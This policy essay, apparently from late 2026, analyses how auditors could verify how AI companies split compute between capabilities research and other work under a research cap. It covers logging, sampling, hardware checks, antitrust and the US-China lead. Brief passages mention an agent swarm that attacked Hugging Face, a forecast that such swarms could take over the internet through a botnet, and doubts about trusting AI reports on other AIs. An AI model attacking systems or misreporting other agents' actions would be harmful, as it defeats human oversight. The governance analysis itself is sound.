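The company first builds a database of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time, the number of chip-hours and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the company also records the code and data, the agent that launched the job, and any jobs or agents it launched in turn. For customer use, the company records the model, the amount of text and whether any of that text later feeds into training. A single agent may start many others, so an auditor needs the links between jobs to trace them all back to a project.

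In the mock log that accompanies the proposal, one training job takes 96,000 chip-hours and one customer's use takes 0.4. If real logs are this uneven, auditors could examine each of the largest jobs and only a sample of the rest.

The company then converts its chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent of one H100. This is less straightforward than it sounds, because a newer chip may be much better at some jobs than at others. Suppose a company has 100 H100s and 100 newer chips. The official rate counts each newer chip as 2.5 H100s, but for research it does the work of 4. If the company puts all its research on the newer chips, it reports that research takes

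250 ÷ 350 = 71%

of its compute. At the rate that applies to research, the share would be 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their conversion rates, which would let outsiders challenge them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn more generally that ambiguities in how developers count compute create loopholes in laws that rely on the count.

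After the conversion, the company uses both AI systems and people to sort its jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The proposal's broad definition of capabilities research leaves a company less room to relabel its work, but it makes some useful safety work compete with ordinary capabilities research for compute under a cap. Casper and colleagues want accounting standards that avoid discouraging developers from reducing risk, and a cap based on this definition might discourage them.

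The classifier's mistakes probably won't cancel out, because a company has a strong reason to dispute a job wrongly counted as capabilities research and very little reason to mention one wrongly left out.

The company separately estimates its idle compute, counting spare chips, chips out of service and new racks not yet in use.

### Publication and an example

Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish a disclosure about every two weeks. It would give the division of compute, the method, the likely error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, which the company would draw at random, with larger projects more likely to be drawn.

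The sample would soon expose careless or widespread mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appeared among the 30 would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%

If only 2% did, the chance would be 45% in one disclosure but 97% over six disclosures (about three months). These figures assume that readers recognise a mislabelled project when they see it. They might not, since the company writes the descriptions.

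The next table applies the percentages from Larsen and Dean's example to an invented company with chips equivalent to a million H100s. The company must account for 336 million chip-hours over two weeks. The last column adds records that an auditor could plausibly compare with each figure.

| Use of compute | Share | Million H100-hours | Possible cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 63.8 | Bills and payments |
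| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 6.7 | Sources of training data |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 13.4 | Volume of customer traffic |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 215.0 | Code, data and job records |
| Other research | 4% | 13.4 | Random sample of projects |
| Idle | 7% | 23.5 | Electricity records |

The small categories matter more once a company has to cut its capabilities research. Under a 15% cap, this company could use about 50 million chip-hours for that research. Its idle chips could add nearly half that amount, so auditors would have to make sure they were idle.

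Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel where false reports carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, and move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect legal liability to make companies check their own reports, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not lying.

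According to Bracewell's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures In Focus* (2026), the enforcement director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in October that the agency would act when companies' disclosures to investors about AI fell short. But his concern was for investors, and a company could understate its research compute without harming them. They might even profit from the faster progress. A dedicated law would probably be a better tool for checking compute use.

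A developer's published account of its compute use would have little value without an audit. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from the public documents of 12 model developers and found that only 21% were directly verifiable from the accompanying information.

### Where the figures could go wrong

The most basic weakness is that some compute may never enter the log. A company might use chips through a partner, supplier or subsidiary, or fail to declare some of its own. Auditors can't find this compute by checking the log, so they need separate evidence about chips, such as purchase records, leases and visits to data centres.

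Disputes over mislabelled research are harder to settle, because people can honestly disagree about the right label. Larsen and Dean worry most about mislabelling and outside compute, partly because both can happen without anyone deciding to deceive. When managers have a target to meet, staff may interpret every doubtful case in the most convenient way. The proposal would therefore have companies state explicitly that they are doing neither. An executive who signed such a statement would find it harder to claim later that the rule was unclear.

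The log has a field for customer use that feeds into training, but the company may not know at the time whether it will train on a conversation. An auditor would have to start from the finished training data and work backwards.

Privacy rules limit what auditors can read. The developer agrees not to keep some customers' text, so the log for those customers would include the account, the model and the amount of text but not the content. An auditor could notice that one account was using an unusually large amount of compute, but could not tell from the log whether it was generating training data. Auditors could ask for other evidence about the largest of these accounts. Demanding the text itself would force companies to break promises to hospitals, banks and other customers with good reasons for secrecy.

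Larsen and Dean think the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only publishes how it divides its compute gains little from lying about it, but once a cap applies, every chip-hour it hides gives it an advantage over its rivals. With additional measures, they claim, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. That figure is their estimate for an auditing system that was still a proposal when they published it, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of their plan.

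Whether a 6% error is small enough depends on the cap. Suppose the error lets a company hide capabilities research that uses 6% of its total compute. The table repeats the earlier calculation for a company that starts at 64% and doubles its total compute every seven months.

| Cap | Share actually used | Delay if the company obeys | Delay if it hides 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 21% | 15 months | 11 months |
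| 5% | 11% | 26 months | 18 months |

Most of the delay remains in both cases. An audit this accurate could easily tell whether a company had cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute or had done nothing. But it could not enforce a cap that fell fast enough to keep research compute constant, because after three years that cap would be about 0.4%, far below the audit's margin of error.

### Who could do the auditing

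Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, are the closest thing AI developers have to compute auditors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for organisations such as METR to have ongoing, employee-like access to companies' systems and training processes (summarised in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*). METR's later assessment of Anthropic used internal figures for training compute, so at least one developer has been willing to show such figures to outsiders.

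On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations may see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and saved copies of models. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. An auditor of compute would also need the records of whoever assigns the chips, buys them and bills customers.

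thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be left out of Apollo's reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. That last condition would matter a great deal in a compute audit, because the best evidence about the purpose of a job will often be what the people responsible say about it.

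Auditors would also have far too much to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which produced about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. METR spent about $400,000 analysing them with AI, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reading the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag in a week would cost about $30 million. Most of those are probably much shorter, but a compute audit would still have to rely on samples.

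METR also had to keep asking OpenAI to raise its usage limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The company under investigation therefore controlled how fast the investigators could work. METR was also unsure whether it could trust its AI systems' account of what other AI systems had done. An auditor who uses AI to classify a developer's research would have the same doubt, especially if the AI came from that developer.

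Accounting and consulting firms could take on the parts of the work that resemble a financial audit, such as counting chips and reading contracts. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) draws on the firm's work for the AI company G42, where it helped design and set up a controlled environment that supports a compute compliance framework. The firm wants independent oversight to become a permanent part of how companies deploy AI, and discloses that it has a stake in the matter. The paper does not settle how to accredit the overseers, prevent conflicts of interest or decide who is liable for mistakes.

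Government auditors would be harder for a company to refuse. A law could let them enter data centres and demand records, and they could compare a company's figures with export and electricity data. Their main weakness is that they lack staff who understand frontier research. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, which might pay for some of this expertise. Governments could also give embedded evaluators legal powers and hire them directly, so that their income did not depend on the company.

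Whistleblowers can reveal what neither the log nor the auditors have found. A sizable secret research project needs chips, electricity and managers' approval, so a number of people would probably know about it. The institute recommends legal protection for people who report problems with automated research. But automation weakens this safeguard, since a project that once needed 50 engineers may later need only a few people and many agents. Larsen and Dean also consider conspiracies hidden from a company's leaders, in which case the chief executive would be signing a false statement in good faith.

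### Hardware and data centre verification

Technical tools could reduce how much auditors have to trust developers. One is attestation, in which a secure part of a chip signs a record of the software the chip has loaded. Some current AI chips already offer this, mainly to protect customers' data. Attestation lets an auditor confirm that a machine loaded an approved program, but the auditor still has to know what the program does and why someone is running it. More ambitious designs would pass all data entering or leaving the chip through a tamper-resistant processor, perhaps by changing the chip's network card, so that auditors would not have to trust the chip itself.

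*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another design, which combines network taps (devices that copy the data passing between servers) with a separate set of auditing machines. These machines repeat parts of the recorded work and compare the results. For example, if a company claims that a server was answering questions with a particular model, rerunning that model on the same questions should produce the same answers. The machines then output only a disclosure in a format that both sides have agreed on. This could be useful where a company refuses to let a rival government's inspectors read its code.

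The design's security depends on repeating the computation and physically monitoring the site. Under the plan, zero-knowledge proofs would replace the repeated computation if they become practical. Such a proof would show, without revealing the data, that a computation ran as the company claims. Researchers have built zero-knowledge proof systems for machine learning, but these systems cannot yet handle frontier training.

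Honest companies would sometimes fail these checks because of faulty equipment. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that developers of the system must first learn what usually causes false alarms. The two sides should also agree on a procedure in which the company discloses more at each stage, until both can tell whether a technical error or cheating caused the failure.

Network taps would be best at showing that nobody is training a model on a given set of servers. They would be much less useful for distinguishing research agents from customers' agents, since both are trained models answering requests. Auditors could confirm which model ran and what it wrote, but somebody would still have to decide whether the work was capabilities research.

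| Tool | What it could show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences and shipment reports | Where some of the chips went | In force |
| Electricity records, inspections and satellite images | How large and how busy a site is | Available |
| Attestation by current chips | Which software a chip loaded | In limited use |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a computation ran as claimed | Research prototypes |
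| Network taps with repeated computation | Which models ran, and whether training took place | Design |
| Tamper-resistant processor that guards a chip's data | Whether the chip's work follows set rules | Proposal |
| Fully verifiable data centre | What runs at the whole site | Proposal |

The Institute for Progress recommends a programme to develop the tools that are not yet ready. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy prototypes. The consortium would arrange shared hardware on which governments, companies and nonprofits could test the prototypes, hold prize competitions funded by philanthropy, and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two federal research funders, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation, would run their own research programmes. Intelligence agencies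 would develop ways to monitor compute without the cooperation of those being monitored.

Fist and colleagues want this technology mainly so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements, but a verifiable data centre could also help with a domestic checkpoint. If a law required companies to do all their capabilities research at such sites, auditors would have to classify only the work done there. At other sites, they could check that the chips were serving customers or switched off. Companies would still have an incentive to disguise research at those other sites as something else, but the auditors' task would be smaller.

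David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, so they cannot help a government that wants to act immediately. David thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres start up again. He describes himself as a non-expert and wrote the survey partly with AI, but his conclusion fits the institute's emphasis on prototypes and testing. A government checking companies in its own country is in a better position, since it can send in auditors and prosecute executives who lie to them.

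### Which limits need these disclosures

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every way of slowing AI research, short of switching off the chips, needs disclosures of this kind. A company can break any rule by using compute that the auditors aren't watching. The auditors therefore have to establish both that the company uses its visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute.

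His argument covers rules that do not mention compute, such as a waiting period before a new model may assist research. Auditors would have to check that no internal job uses the model early, and that the company is not getting the same help through an outside customer. Rules about safeguards raise a similar problem. They have to bar a company that has not met the required standard from doing something, such as training a larger model, and auditors must check every data centre where the company might do it anyway.

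Lifland has only medium confidence in these arguments. They are easier to judge if counting chips is treated separately from sorting research in detail, because some limits seem to need only a chip count.

| Limit | Must auditors count all chips? | Must they sort research from other work? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new data centres | No | No |
| Shutdown of existing data centres | Yes | No |
| All compute to customers | Yes | No, but they must check that the customers are genuine |
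| Ban on large training runs | Yes, at least in large clusters | Only to recognise training |
| Limit on models' measured capability | Yes, to rule out hidden models | No |
| Waiting period before new models assist research | Yes | Yes |
| Cap on capabilities research | Yes | Yes |

A ban on new data centres is the clearest exception, because inspectors can see whether anyone is building one. But developers could still use every existing chip for research, and *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* lists the ban among the measures with significant drawbacks.

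The pause that sends all compute to customers is a better test, since it would stop most capabilities research. The AI Futures Project calls this option relatively simple to enforce. Any training or internal research would be a violation, so auditors would not have to decide whether an experiment was about safety or capabilities. They could compare the number of chips with customers' bills and network traffic, though they would still need to find hidden chips and fake customers.

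Limits on training runs are an intermediate case. Lifland grants, for the sake of argument, that auditors could verify a delay to training runs without disclosures, but he replies that researchers would keep improving software during the delay. This would risk a sudden jump when the next run began, and China or other competitors might steal the unused improvements before then. To prevent this, a rule would also have to limit the research that produces the improvements, and auditors would have to identify that research.

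Auditors could instead measure results. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using the measure to help with pacing. A limit on measured capability would cover gains from better algorithms as well as extra compute, however the company labeled its research. But auditors can test only the models they know about, so they would still need some assurance that the company was not training another one elsewhere. They would also learn of a capability only after a model had it. Tests would therefore work best as a check on the company's disclosures. If a company reported using a small share of its compute for research while its models improved as fast as ever, auditors would have reason to examine that report more closely.

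Lifland is probably right that nearly every serious limit needs a reliable count of chips and some evidence of how the company uses them. Sorting research, the least reliable part of the disclosures, is necessary only for limits that let a company continue some of its capabilities research or decide which models may help with it. Companies are most likely to accept these limits, because a complete halt would hurt them much more. A government that had to act before auditors could sort research reliably could begin by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers and to keep full logs in the meantime. Companies could also start the logs voluntarily, which would let auditors find mistakes before anyone had much to gain from hiding them.

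## Rival developers, the law and China

The last premise of the case for a checkpoint is that developers will keep to it despite competition from rivals. An American developer's rivals include other American companies, which a law or an agreement could bind, and Chinese developers, which American law doesn't cover.

### Why no developer wants to stop alone

Suppose two equally advanced developers would each rather both stop than both carry on. Each will still carry on if it expects the other to, to avoid falling behind, and may carry on even if it expects the other to stop, to take the lead. Felstead (2026) adds in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it ought to keep going. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed a Future of Life Institute letter asking developers to pause training for six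 months, but no developer paused.

Verification solves part of this problem. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Developers that want to stop can keep such a promise once they can see what their rivals are doing. But an agreement also needs penalties if it includes a developer that would rather lead alone, because that developer will cheat if it can.

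Some companies' safety policies take this competition into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. If every leading company reserves such a right, one careless release could weaken safeguards at all of them.

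Even a short delay can erase much of a developer's lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Dario Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls that Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

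Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the latest delay made headlines, but this is weak evidence that investors were untroubled, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. Because rivals cannot verify the pause, they have little reason to match it.

### Amodei's two essays

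In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is his fear that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He thinks such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

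Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers use the time for safety work.

His September plan has three steps. First, each leading company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

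Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law based on five principles:

- Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models and can block training as well as release.
- Embedded evaluators check what companies actually do.
- Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
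- An agency sets capability thresholds, and blocks models that pass them without matching safety and security.

He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes people can build it safely.

Neither essay sets a limit on compute, though the first raises the possibility. Holland & Knight lists training compute among the things that companies might coordinate under Amodei's second step, along with the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. According to Parekh, Amodei suggested in September either limiting the compute used for capabilities research or blocking models that lacked adequate safeguards. By November he preferred the second, because it rewards companies for making models safer instead of only slowing them down.

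Compute could still matter under his preferred method, because the planned amount is one of the few things an agency could know about a model before training starts.

Compute may also determine which companies the law covers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes a critic who says that draft legislation from Anthropic would cover models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Today's leading models use about 10²⁷, and the laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. The critic argues that this threshold would burden much smaller companies, but it would also keep covering capable models for longer. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then in about four years a developer will need only 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that takes 10²⁷ now.

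### Supporters and critics

Other developers quickly endorsed the first essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among the supporters. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, but OpenAI's proposal in November gave government no role. The companies therefore agree more on the need to slow down than on who should enforce it.

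Many critics suspect Anthropic of self-interest. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls the plan a classic way to raise rivals' costs, since a burden Anthropic accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. It also complains that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at his botnet forecast. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that heavy regulation will crush new companies, and objects to links between Anthropic and one of METR's funders. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning.

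A proposal can be sound even if its backers would gain from it, but a cap on the share of compute used for AI research would be especially hard on newcomers. A company with millions of customers could shift chips from research to serving them. Under a 15% cap, a start-up with no customers would have to leave 85% of its chips idle or use them for safety research. Exempting companies below a certain size would remove most of this problem, as long as large companies could not split up their research to qualify.

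Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the US resume, but only as fast as it had to. thezvi likes most of the five principles but doubts that audits and risk reports would do much to restrain a company that wanted to game them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

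### The antitrust problem

American companies that agreed on a common checkpoint might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, regardless of any justification.

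Holland & Knight warns that a court could view a pacing agreement as a limit on output. A joint promise to slow capability development would look much worse than a joint promise to fund safety research while each company set its own timetable. An agreement to cap research compute is closer to the first, because it restricts something companies need to develop new products.

An appeal to safety might not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. Felstead describes a 1978 case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this defence. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on outsiders. But even if federal officials approved of the agreement, a company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of years of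 litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general.

The risk depends on the design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The table gives his assessment of three versions of the scheme and of a law that requires the same pauses.

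| Who commits to the pause | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low | Rivals may carry on |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate | One company's failed test still restrains the others |
| The developers sign an agreement with one another | High, possibly illegal per se | Clear terms and penalties help to prove an illegal agreement |
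| A law obliges them all to stop | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

A precise cap, regular audits and penalties for cheating would make a compute checkpoint effective, but they would also make the agreement between developers easier to prove in court.

Existing safe harbours (rules that shield certain conduct from liability) offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. The firm's main example is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and companies that register a venture are liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. A shared safety laboratory would fit the Act's description of a joint research venture much better than an agreement to do less research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses joint testing, information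 sharing and pooled resources as other ways for developers to cooperate.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead hopes new guidelines will explain when a court could judge a pause by the rule of reason. Amodei suggests that government could mediate between companies or waive antitrust restrictions. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and prefers a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

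Besides antitrust, Holland & Knight mentions legal risks involving trade secrets, private lawsuits and directors' duties to the company, which could matter more now that Anthropic has public shareholders. Until a law requires checkpoints, developers are probably safest adopting similar ones independently, perhaps by following government guidelines.

### What the US government could order

It is unclear whether the government could impose a limit without a new law. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require companies to slow down, but accepts that some of the group's proposals may need approval from Congress. Creating an agency with the power to compel audits may also require a new law. The group mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, as one way to control the supply of compute.

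President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Critics objected that Congress had meant the act to increase production, not to regulate research. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Withholding chips from private research would go much further beyond the act's usual use than requiring reports did, so companies would have a stronger case against it in court.

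The current White House is unlikely to pursue compute checkpoints. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration has since promoted the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump has also signed an order to curtail state AI laws, though Parekh notes that states have continued to pass them.

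Congress may be more willing. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. States can act sooner, and Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that they can exceed in most areas.

The choice of limit also affects who will oppose it. Parekh points out that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not. This is true of a cap on a company's total compute, which Nvidia would have good reason to resist. A cap on the share used for research could increase demand by giving companies a reason to buy more chips. Voters may care less about chip sales than investors do. Candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centres won in Texas,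 Ohio and Georgia.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

The strongest political objection to American limits is that China would take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. In December, ChinaTalk estimated that China was six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

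ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. That comparison uses public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so ChinaTalk suggests the true gap may be about two months longer.

The second figure is based on an estimate by the Institute for Progress that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, the institute calculates that this should give the US a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers recover about half of that lead by distilling American models.

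A rough calculation supports the 13-month estimate. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 16-fold in about 12 months. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, the same growth takes about 10 months. The estimate for distillation is weaker because the institute had to rely on scarce evidence, such as experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

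Distillation is one of several advantages of following the leading developers. ChinaTalk calls these advantages "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. A Chinese developer can learn which methods work before paying to test them. It may be able to buy new training data and environments at a much lower price a few months after American companies paid a premium for them. It can also steal models or hear about new techniques through researchers.

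The two groups' estimates agree more closely than they seem to. If the American frontier stopped moving, Chinese developers would gain less from it as they got closer, and would have to close the last part of the gap largely through their own work. Catching up would therefore take longer than the present gap suggests. ChinaTalk's 13 to 14 months and the AI Futures Project's year are both estimates of how long it might take.

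### Why a US slowdown might slow China

The same reasoning suggests what would happen if the US slowed down without stopping. Suppose that Chinese developers working alone would be T months behind, and that following American work always closes the same fraction of that gap. The actual lead is now L months. If American limits delay progress by D months, the remaining lead is

L × (1 − D/T)

With ChinaTalk's figures, L is about 6.5 and T about 13.5, so each month of delay shortens the US lead by only about half a month. The table compares this with a case in which China doesn't depend on American work at all, and with the AI Futures Project's figures (L = 6 and T = 12).

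| Delay to US progress | Lead if China does not depend on the US | Lead with ChinaTalk's figures | Lead with the AI Futures Project's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 9 months | China leads by 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | China leads by 5.5 | 0.7 | None |

By this calculation, the US could delay for six months and keep about half its lead. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap to cause a one-year delay, which would use up nearly all of the lead. ChinaTalk is more optimistic, partly because the American advantage in chips is so large. If developers in both countries now use a similar share of their compute for research, a US company that cut its research compute by a factor of 4.3 would still have nearly four times as much as a Chinese competitor.

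Holding back finished models could increase the American lead over China. If American companies kept developing but released each model six months later, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The delay would not slow automated research inside the American companies, so it cannot replace a checkpoint, but a government could combine the two.

China might slow down less than these figures imply. One reason is that Chinese developers might use compute more efficiently because they have less of it. ChinaTalk finds this unconvincing, since companies with more compute can run more experiments and American developers can also adopt Chinese innovations.

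The gap may already be smaller. According to an article that Hot Air quotes, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single public index is weak evidence of the overall gap, especially if Chinese developers have copied the skills it tests. But a model doesn't have to lead in everything to be dangerous, and Chinese developers often publish their models for anyone to download.

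Automated research could also make a lead measured in months less reliable. In September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and Chinese research institutions published a plan for AI that would eventually improve the methods used to build its successors. If this worked, a Chinese developer might close the gap much faster than past trends suggest, though the developer would still have fewer chips for its experiments and research agents.

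To prevent distillation, American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and block accounts that seem to be extracting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures reduce the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes resellers who provide access to Claude and sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning is least effective for coding agents, the ones with the skill that matters most for automated research, because customers can still see their code and actions.

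If the US could stop all drafting, its lead would grow to about 13.5 months, so it could delay its own progress by six months and still have a slightly larger lead than today. But a US slowdown would no longer slow China, so each month of delay would shorten the US lead by a full month. A government should not expect both a longer lead from stopping distillation and an indirect slowdown in China.

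The supply of chips is at least as important. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have excellent researchers but are held back by a shortage of compute. As an American competitor, Anthropic benefits from export controls, but ChinaTalk's figures support its argument. According to thezvi, Amodei supports three bills that would tighten these controls. One of them, the Chip Security bill, originally called for checks on the location of exported AI chips. If controls failed while American companies were limiting their own research compute, the US could lose its main advantage.

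### What an international limit would add

On either estimate, the US can slow down alone for about a year at most before China catches up. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could extend this to years and potentially decades, because slowing down would no longer shrink a country's lead. Governments would also have time to replace simple compute limits with rules that are harder to design, such as limits on assessed risk.

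China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's approach by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run Global Times called the first essay a "Cold War playbook". But China's AI safety framework warns of accelerating self-improvement, and the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The AI Futures Project thinks China might choose similar limits for its own safety if the US went first. Even if it didn't, officials and auditors would gain experience that could help with a later agreement.

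An international limit would need much stronger verification than a domestic one, because inspectors in another country must get permission from a government that may be helping to hide the chips. That government could also tamper with equipment or interfere with its supply. The AI Futures Project therefore wants network taps and other hardware checks ready before an agreement.

Undeclared compute, which the group calls "dark compute", is the most serious gap. It includes chips that a participating country hides and chips in countries that never joined. If one American company hid a few chips during a year's slowdown, it would gain some advantage, but other companies would keep doing some research and the government could lift the cap. During a long international pause, even a slow secret project can catch up with everyone else and then overtake them, because everyone else has stopped.

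Better algorithms make hidden chips more dangerous over time. Suppose a country hides 10,000 H100s at ten sites of 1,000 chips each, a size that Scher and colleagues were not sure inspectors could find. If its researchers triple algorithmic efficiency every year, the hidden chips do the work of this many chips with today's algorithms:

| Time since the agreement began | Equivalent number of H100s |
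|---|---|
| 1 year | 30,000 |
| 3 years | 270,000 |
| 5 years | 2.4 million |

After five years, the secret project would have more effective compute than Google DeepMind's entire estimated chip stock at the end of 2025. This is close to a worst case, because so few chips might not support enough experiments to keep efficiency tripling, and scattered sites are harder to use for one large training run. But the country could publish nothing and use any methods it stole from others.

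Governments can reduce this danger most easily before an agreement begins, by recording who buys each new chip and where it goes. Inspectors will then have a list to check. Chips that disappear before these records exist will be much harder to find, and the AI Futures Project recommends acting now to keep their number small.
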